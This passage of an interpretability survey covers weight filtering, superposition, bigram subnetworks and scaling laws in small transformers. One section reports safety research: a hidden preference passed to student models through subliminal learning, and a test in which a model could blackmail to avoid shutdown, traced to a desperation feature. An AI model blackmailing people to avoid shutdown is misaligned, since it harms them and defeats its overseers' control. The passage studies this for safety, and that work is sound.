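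Weights into the MLP features can be even more misleading. One feature is active almost only on newlines, and its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. These have little effect because the position signals arriving through attention almost cancel them. The weights with the most effect are negative and come from whitespace tokens. The signal that the text is code comes through attention, and the negative weights keep the feature from activating on ordinary whitespace in the same passages.

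The researchers sampled 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness and measured each one's helpfulness on a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

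### Removing the least effective weights

The researchers then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

This worked far better than removing the smallest weights first. But even with 85% removed, about 17 times as many virtual weights remained as the original model has parameters. When only 1% remained, which is roughly the original number of parameters, the predictions were much worse.

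Helpfulness measures a weight's value more directly, but it takes too much compute to calculate for all 331 million weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped on average and 12.7% had no effect. Counting only the clearly helpful weights still leaves tens of millions to interpret.

However, the 47.6% figure is a poor indication of how many weights the model needs. For pairs that never occur, every negative weight to a logit counts as helpful and every positive one as harmful. If accidental weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, about half of them will count as helpful, however little they matter. Helpful and harmful weights differ much more in total effect than in number. In the sample, the helpful effects added up to about 13 times the harmful ones.

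Turner, Wu and Batson also estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, and keeping 99% would require 13.6%, or 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many at once could have a different effect.

Both scores also depend on what counts as a weight of zero. Adding the same vector to every row of W_U does not affect the predictions, but it changes the effect of removing a single weight, so the measurements are worth repeating after subtracting the average row.

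### Tokens may be the wrong units

Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that filtering alone will not turn this model into a sparse one that people can read. They doubt a better score would help much, because too many of the weights are useful. They suspect the problem is using tokens and transcoder features as the units.

The same model can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words, 1,000 tokens begin them, and every token in the first group makes every token in the second more likely. This rule takes a million weights between individual tokens, all of them helpful, so no filter should remove them. If the units are instead the properties "ends a word" and "begins a word", the rule takes 2,001 weights: 1,000 to mark which tokens end words, one to connect the two properties, and 1,000 to mark which tokens begin words.

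The earlier question of whether tokens are the features also applies to weights. If a zero-layer transformer mostly uses properties that tokens share, its millions of token-to-token weights could reduce to a much shorter list. Token-specific pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" would still need their own weights. Turner, Wu and Batson have not found better units for their model, so its computation may be dense in any units. They also mention that some of their transcoder's features, and probably the attention heads, respond to unrelated things, which could make the model look denser than it is.

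Researchers are trying several other ways to get a readable set of connections. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of a model's components instead of scoring them one at a time. At each step, they choose a random k, switch off most of the influence of everything outside the top k, and adjust the ranking to lower the loss. This accounts for how components work together, but someone still has to choose the components.

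Another approach splits up the parameters themselves. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a method called VPD split about 28 million parameters of a four-layer language model into 38,912 simple parts. It left out the embeddings, which are the only parameters in a tied zero-layer transformer. Turner, Wu and Batson expect parts found this way to interfere similarly, because the parts also communicate through the residual stream.

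A third option is to make the connections sparse during training. In *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, jacobcd52 trains features that each depend on only a few earlier features. In preliminary results, both the features and their connections often seemed interpretable, but allowing fewer connections made the reconstruction less accurate. Sparse connections can also be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson cite a replication of related work on transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, in which the small circuits extracted did not always match what the model computed.

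### Whether safety research can ignore interference

If interference weights never matter for safety, researchers can filter them out and look for dangerous behavior in the remaining weights. Olah and colleagues think this premise is probably at least roughly right for alignment, but they are not fully convinced and say it needs serious scrutiny. They suggest that whether researchers can understand a whole model from its weights may depend on the answer.

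The case for ignoring these weights is that training strengthens connections that lower the loss. If training had produced a harmful strategy, the weights behind it would need to affect the output reliably, so they should have high effectiveness. In the tiny model, weights that raise the loss never reached the highest levels of effectiveness. But a weight can help predict text and still contribute to dangerous behavior, so filtering by the loss would not remove that danger.

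Effectiveness is an average over ordinary text, so it can miss contexts where a weight matters. The weight from "IN" to "utions" has little effect because other paths keep "utions" unlikely. In a context where those paths failed, a weight of 3 would multiply the odds of "utions" by 20. An attacker could search for such contexts.

Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a network fail, gives some support to this worry. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and an image classifier suggesting that superposition is one cause of such failures. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that natural inputs activate few features at once, which keeps interference small, but an attacker can create combinations of features that never occur naturally. An attacker has far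 fewer inputs to choose from with a zero-layer transformer, because it takes one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, one could check its output for every possible input.

Overlapping output vectors can also pass on a hidden preference. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained student models to imitate a teacher that favored a particular name, but removed the name's token from the training loss. The students still gave the name an average probability of 0.40, about 2,500 times its previous value. The teacher had also raised the probabilities of tokens with similar output vectors. To imitate that, a student has to move its final vector toward those tokens' output vectors, which also raises the name's logit.

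The effect almost disappeared when Madl, using a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, made the name's output vector perpendicular to those of its neighbors. Random edits of the same size did not have this result. These overlaps may not be interference in the strict sense, since similar vectors for related words usually help prediction. But a weight that is useful on ordinary text can evidently still carry an unintended preference. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, spread differently, reaching students mainly through the rest of the network.

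There is also some evidence that filtered weights help safety researchers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) weighted the connections between features by how often the features are active together, which reduces the influence of connections that ordinary text never uses. The language model Opus 4.7 then had to predict which feature in each of ten groups of similar-looking features would change a model's answer if suppressed. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, its average score improved from 0.446 to 0.355 when it could also see each feature's strongest filtered connections.

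They applied the same method to several features related to desperation, in a test where a model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it. It was also the only one that made the model choose blackmail when strengthened. Neither experiment compared the filtered connections with the raw ones, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from removing interference.

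## What the small models show about large ones

Nobody uses a zero-layer transformer to write text, so findings about it matter mainly if they carry over to larger models. Some findings do, though usually in a weaker form.

### The direct path in a deep model

Leaving normalization aside, the logits of a deep transformer are

logits = W_U W_E t + W_U (r₁ + r₂ + …)

where r_k is what layer k adds to the residual stream. The first term is the direct path. In a deep model, training no longer pushes this term toward the bigram table.

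To see where training does push it, suppose each entry of the direct path could move freely. The gradient then has the same form as in a zero-layer transformer:

P(a) [ q̄(b | a) − P(b | a) ]

where q̄(b | a) is the full model's probability for b, averaged over all contexts that end in a. The updates stop when the full model's average predictions match the bigram table. The direct path only has to supply what the other layers leave out, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a kind of residual.

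Suppose token b follows token a 90% of the time and token c follows it 10% of the time. A zero-layer transformer needs a logit gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, between b and c to match these frequencies. In a larger model, suppose the earlier tokens always determine which of the two comes next, and the other layers add 10 to the correct token's logit. Changing the direct path's gap from 2.2 to zero then changes the loss by less than 0.0001 nats. So a large model's W_U W_E may look nothing like the bigram table, even if its predictions match the bigram statistics perfectly.

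In models with tied weights, such as GPT-2, the direct path can be an obstacle because it mostly predicts a repeat of the current token. Elhage and colleagues also found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. These neurons may delete information from the residual stream, possibly including parts of the original embedding. If so, the direct path would still appear in the equation, but the neurons' output would cancel some of it.

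The final normalization divides the whole residual stream by its size, which varies between contexts. If the layers make the stream ten times longer, the direct path's contribution to the logits shrinks tenfold. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations because it can be merged into the neighboring weights, up to a variable scaling. This is reasonable for comparing two entries in the same column of W_U W_E, but an entry's absolute size does not determine how much it matters.

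The zero-layer model may be a better guide to how large models learn than to what they contain after training. *Context Staircase* (2026) splits the gradient of a token's embedding in a full transformer into contributions from the direct path, the attention paths and the feed-forward paths. The direct path's contribution depends on which tokens follow the current one, as in a zero-layer transformer. This fits earlier findings that language models go through a phase early in training when their predictions are too close to the bigram table.

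### Subnetworks that predict bigrams

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen looked for bigram prediction in the rest of the network. They took trained Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to a billion parameters and asked which weights they could set to zero so that the remaining weights would predict the next token from the current token alone.

Their method leaves the weights frozen and learns a mask over them. Each weight gets a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it, and training adjusts these numbers to minimize

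cross-entropy with the bigram table + λ × (average mask value)

The second term rewards switching weights off. During training, the method gradually forces the mask values toward 0 or 1, so each weight ends up either in the subnetwork or out of it. A larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork.

To score a subnetwork, Chang and Bergen compared its surprisal on each token, which is minus the log of the probability it gave that token, with the surprisal from the bigram table. The best subnetworks had correlations above 0.96, while the full models agreed with the bigram table much less:

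| Model | Best subnetwork's correlation with bigrams | Full model's correlation with bigrams |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.961 | 0.737 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.986 | 0.583 |

The correlation stopped improving at roughly 10 million active weights, regardless of model size. Much smaller subnetworks also did well, including one in Pythia 1B that reached 0.959 with about 1.4 million weights (0.17%).

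These counts leave out the embedding and unembedding, which the method always keeps. In Pythia 1B, those two matrices hold about 200 million parameters, so the subnetwork is a small addition to a large lookup table. Correlation is also a lenient measure. A subnetwork whose surprisals were all half the correct values would have a correlation of 1, although its probabilities would be badly wrong.

If the mask removed every weight it could, only the direct path and the normalization would remain. The correlation rises as the mask keeps more weights, so the direct path alone evidently does not hold the full bigram table. The subnetwork is concentrated in the first feed-forward layer, which makes the closest small model an attention-free transformer with a feed-forward layer rather than a zero-layer transformer.

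The first layer also changes what the residual stream represents. For each layer, Chang and Bergen fitted one linear map from its activations to the token embeddings and another to the model's final activations. They measured how far each map rotates a typical direction. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the rotation relative to the embeddings from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the rotation relative to the final activations from 71 to 46 degrees. After one layer, the activations are already closer to a prediction of the next token than to a description of the current one. The bigram subnetworks reproduced this shift, but random subnetworks of the same size mostly did not.

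In GPT-2, tied weights could explain why a layer has to make this turn. But Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so its embeddings could in principle point toward the right predictions from the start, as they do in an untied zero-layer transformer. Pythia's embeddings don't, perhaps because the attention layers also need information about which token is present.

Without the bigram subnetwork, the models produced incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token. Deleting a random subnetwork of the same size had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also trained masks to preserve the full model's predictions instead of the bigram table's. In Pythia 1B, the resulting subnetwork contained 0.93% of the model's weights but 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. The smallest of these subnetworks behaved more like the bigram table than like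 the full model, so bigram prediction seems to be the most useful thing to keep when a model can keep very few weights.

Removing the weights that produce the first layer's output could ruin every kind of prediction, because all later layers learned to work with that output. The deletion results therefore don't show that large models mostly rely on bigrams.

Learning a mask is itself a form of training, which is another reason for caution. Chang and Bergen found subnetworks with high bigram correlations even in models with random weights, particularly after inserting trained embeddings and unembeddings. Finding such a subnetwork is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned this computation. The evidence from deletion and from the overlap between masks is stronger because it concerns the weights that the trained model uses.

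The subnetworks also changed during training. In Pythia 1B, the bigram correlation for a fixed number of weights peaked at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to the bigram table. With 500,000 weights, the correlation fell from 0.949 at this peak to 0.919 at the end of training. Later training may have reused some of these weights for more complicated predictions.

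### Why loss might fall with width

The most ambitious claim that results from small models carry over to large ones concerns scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as the model grows. Liu and colleagues argue that overlap between vectors explains why wider models do better. They tested this in a version of the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* in which feature i appears with probability p_i and some features are much more common than others.

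In weak superposition, the network stores roughly the d most common features without overlap and drops the rest. The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the frequency p_i of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−α), with α above 1, this total falls as d^(−(α−1)). With α = 1.2, doubling the width d reduces the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

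In strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from interference, in proportion to the squared overlaps between the vectors.

The squared overlaps shrink as 1/d because the dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is a sum of d terms, each with a typical size of 1/d and a random sign. The expected square of that sum is d × 1/d², or 1/d. Training can hardly improve on this value, which is already close to the Welch bound. Going from 768 to 1,536 dimensions lowers the mean squared overlap from 0.0013 to 0.00065, and the loss from interference should also halve.

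Liu and colleagues switched between weak and strong superposition by changing the weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the vectors of rare features to zero, which gives weak superposition. A reversed version that pulls every vector toward length 1 gives strong superposition. At the same width d, the networks with strong superposition had lower loss, and it fell roughly as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies.

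The rule fails when the frequencies are very uneven. Only about d²/2 vectors can keep their overlaps uniformly small, so the rarest features have to overlap more. In the experiments, the exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so it exceeded 1 only when α was above about 1.5. Liu and colleagues observed this pattern but did not prove it.

To apply this to language models, they treat tokens as the features. Token frequencies follow a power law with α near 1, for which the toy model gives a loss proportional to 1/d. For the four model families whose unembeddings they measured, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, they fitted the loss as

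loss = C / d^β + a constant for each model family and dataset

and found β = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results. Both are close to 1, though the first is more than two standard errors below it.

These exponents are more informative than the overlaps between unembedding rows, but some of the apparent effect of width could come from depth, because wider models are usually deeper too. In the Chinchilla family, the parameter count grows as about d^2.5. Since a transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its depth times d², depth must grow as about the square root of d.

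Mechanisms other than interference could also give an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, so averaging makes the error fall inversely with width. They think this explanation applies mainly to models with more parameters than they need. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that their analysis covers only the output layer, and that intermediate layers could contribute to the loss in other ways. It suggests testing whether interference also predicts how the loss changes with feature statistics, which would be stronger evidence than a matching exponent.

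Training zero-layer transformers of different widths, as proposed earlier, would be a cleaner test because these models have no depth or context to confuse the result and their minimum loss is known.

### Equal loss from different shapes

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, raises a problem for explanations based on width. Earlier scaling experiments had found that a transformer's loss depends mainly on its number of parameters and hardly at all on its shape. Katta compares two models with the same number of parameters. Model B is twice as wide as model A but has a quarter of the layers. They should have about the same loss, so Katta assumes they have learned the same features.

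Model B has half as many dimensions, summed across its layers. If each model divides the features evenly among its layers, B has to fit twice as many features into each dimension. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, this requires sparser features. But how often a feature occurs depends on the text, which is the same for both models. Katta concludes that two common assumptions cannot both be true: that superposition within layers fully explains how models represent features, and that equally good models trained on the same data learn the same features.

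The argument has a gap, because the compressed-sensing result gives a minimum number of dimensions, and a model can use more. If A uses more than the minimum, B can represent the same features in fewer dimensions without contradiction. It is also doubtful that features divide evenly among layers, since the residual stream can carry one feature through many layers.

Later work suggests a simpler explanation for the equal losses. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, do not discuss Katta's note, but they propose that the loss has separate parts for training time, width and depth:

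loss = c₁ / τ^(1/3) + c₂ / d + c₃ / ℓ + L₀

Here, τ measures the amount of training, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the uncertainty in the text itself. They attribute the width term to interference and the depth term to layers that make similar corrections, so adding layers averages out more of the error. For a fixed number of parameters, the formula implies that loss is lowest when the width term is twice the depth term.

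Suppose the best shape loses 0.20 nats to width and 0.10 to depth. Katta's two models could then look like this:

| Model | Loss from width | Loss from depth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shape | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| A: narrow and deep | 0.288 | 0.048 | 0.336 |
| B: twice as wide, a quarter as deep | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.336 |

A and B have the same loss but make different errors, so there is little reason to assume their features are identical. Neither model's shape is much worse than the best one. Liu and Gore estimate from the Chinchilla data that the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, and that any ratio from about 20 to 180 increases the reducible loss by only a few percent.

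Liu and Gore's evidence for separate width and depth terms is still limited. For Pythia, they estimate three unknowns from six models, and they acknowledge that this is less conclusive than their evidence for the time term. The Chinchilla models cover more combinations of width and depth, and they fit the formula well. Most earlier theories instead trace the exponents to power laws in the data. Liu and Gore suggest that these theories may describe an earlier stage of training.

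Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, varied the shape directly by training transformers with 152 configurations and at most 50 million parameters. The best depth grew as the 0.46 power of the number of parameters, which implies that the best width grew as only about the 0.27 power. Liu and Gore's formula predicts the one-third power for both. The models may have been too small for the formula to apply. They also processed text one byte at a time, with a vocabulary of only 256 tokens, so tokens alone would not force much overlap in a model a few hundred dimensions wide.

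Sun and colleagues also caution that the overlaps in a single bottleneck do not directly describe how a deep network turns inputs into outputs. They instead measured how strongly the whole network's output responds to small changes in its input, and how much the responses to different inputs overlap. Among models with the same number of parameters, the correlation between this measure and the loss was at least 0.95 at sizes of 10 million parameters or more, but slightly negative at 1 and 1.6 million.

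### Many features at once

At each position, the residual stream of a zero-layer transformer holds one token at a time. In a large model, it may also have to represent the topic, the language, the word's grammatical role and who is speaking, and interference from these features adds up.

If any two features overlap by at most μ, one active feature can disturb the reading of another by at most μ, and k active features can disturb it by up to kμ. To keep this worst case fixed, μ has to shrink as 1/k. Typical overlaps shrink as 1/√d, where d is the width, so the width has to grow roughly as k².

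*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a proof that no arrangement can avoid this growth, apart from logarithmic factors, if one linear map has to recover every combination of k features out of n, where k is small compared with n. A decoder that searches for a small set of features to explain the vector needs a width proportional only to k ln(n/k), but a transformer layer reads the residual stream through a linear map and does not run such a search.

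Ordinary text is probably much easier than the worst case. If the overlaps have random signs, the typical interference grows as √k instead of k, so the width only has to grow in proportion to k. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, the loss was roughly proportional to the average number of active features but still fell as about 1/d. The relation between width and loss could therefore carry over from zero-layer transformers to models with many active features, even though the amount of interference does not.

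Tokens also take up a smaller share of the space in a large model. Elhage and colleagues ran PCA on the embeddings and unembeddings of wide models and found most of the variation in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. The two matrices shared only some of these directions. The rest of the space was mostly free for the layers to use.

A zero-layer transformer stores only tokens, so it gains nothing by leaving dimensions free. If a model with 768 dimensions used only a quarter of them for tokens, the typical overlap between random token vectors would be 0.072 instead of 0.036. Overlaps could still fall as 1/d if tokens took up about the same fraction of the space at every width, but they would level off if the number of dimensions for tokens were fixed.

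Layers can also correct each other's errors or reinforce each other, which is impossible in a model without layers. In Turner, Wu and Batson's one-layer model, for example, other paths made the accidental weight from "IN" to "utions" nearly harmless. In Dial's model, a feedback loop enlarged dimension 275.

### Misreading a model with one attention layer

Even a very small model is easy to misread once it has attention. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers as a combination of a bigram table and several skip-trigram tables. A skip-trigram links an earlier token, the current token and the next token, as in "keep … in mind". They multiply out the weights to get one table showing how strongly the current token attends to each earlier token, and another showing how each attended token changes the logits.

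Such a model can do more than add up one contribution per skip-trigram. Suppose a text consists of "red" or "blue", then "cat" or "dog", then a colon. The next token is "yes" after "red cat" and "blue dog", and "no" after the other two combinations. A sum with one number for each earlier word can't get all four right, for the same reason that a zero-layer transformer with position embeddings couldn't learn the "red wine" and "fast car" pattern.

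Two attention heads can solve the problem. The first head, attending from the colon, gives "blue" a score of 10, "cat" and "dog" a score of 0, and everything else a score of −10. The softmax turns these scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Attending to "cat" raises "yes" by 5 relative to "no", attending to "dog" lowers "yes" by 5, and attending to "blue" has no effect. The second head works the same way, but with "red" in place of "blue" and the effects of "cat" and "dog" reversed.

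After "red cat", the first head gives nearly all its attention to "cat" and adds about 5 to "yes". After "blue cat", it gives nearly all its attention to "blue", and "cat" adds only about 0.0002 to "yes". The same table entry, from "cat" to "yes", therefore has an effect about 22,000 times larger after "red cat" than after "blue cat". Reading the entries one at a time would miss this, because a word's effect depends on which other words compete for attention. That reading would be accurate if "blue" and "cat" never appeared together in the text, so one also has to know the data.

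Elhage and colleagues do mention in a footnote that attention depends on all the available tokens. The error comes from treating skip-trigrams as independent contributions. A similar error can't occur in a zero-layer transformer, because each entry of W_U W_E always adds the same amount to its logit.

Attention heads also make errors that resemble interference between tokens. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head stores where to attend separately from what to predict, so it cannot adjust every combination of three tokens independently. Similarly, a zero-layer transformer cannot adjust every pair of tokens independently because its vector is too narrow.

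Some findings from small attention models have carried over well to large ones. In models with two attention layers, Elhage and colleagues found heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. They report that large models contain many such heads, built in much the same way. But the analysis of attention-only models does not explain feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

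### Bottlenecks designed to be readable

One can build a model that must use a known code, rather than decode the residual stream after training. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) inserts such a code before every feed-forward layer. The layer then receives only a weighted sum of a few directions from a fixed list, and the model discards the rest of the vector at that point.

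The list is too long to store efficiently, so the model computes each direction from the feature's number. Most directions have entries of +1/√d or −1/√d. The model chooses the sign of each entry by checking whether a certain subset of the binary digits of the feature's number contains an even or odd number of ones. With 1,024 dimensions, the method can produce about a million directions, and no two overlap by more than about 0.06. Among a million random directions, the largest overlap would be about 0.2.

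The directions still outnumber the dimensions and overlap, so superposition remains. But the design makes clear which directions the feed-forward layer uses, because the layer has no other input. A sparse autoencoder trained afterwards, by contrast, might find directions that the model ignores.

The models therefore take considerably more compute to train. The 1.3-billion-parameter version needed 20 billion tokens of text to reach about the same loss as an ordinary transformer trained on 3 billion. Each token also took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long to process, depending on the version. Mack and colleagues estimate that training at this size takes 8 to 14 times as much compute overall. Models trained to have mostly zero weights take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones.

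In three tasks already traced to particular parts of GPT-2, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to the built-in features than to features from sparse autoencoders. But the built-in features scored lower when a language model had to explain what they respond to, at 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for two types of autoencoder. Positive and negative values of the same feature usually meant unrelated things, so the researchers counted them as two features.

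The design also leaves much of the original problem unsolved. Attention layers still read the ordinary residual stream, and the token embeddings are as compressed as before. When Mack and colleagues put the bottleneck before the attention layers as well, the loss was similar, but the features were harder to interpret.
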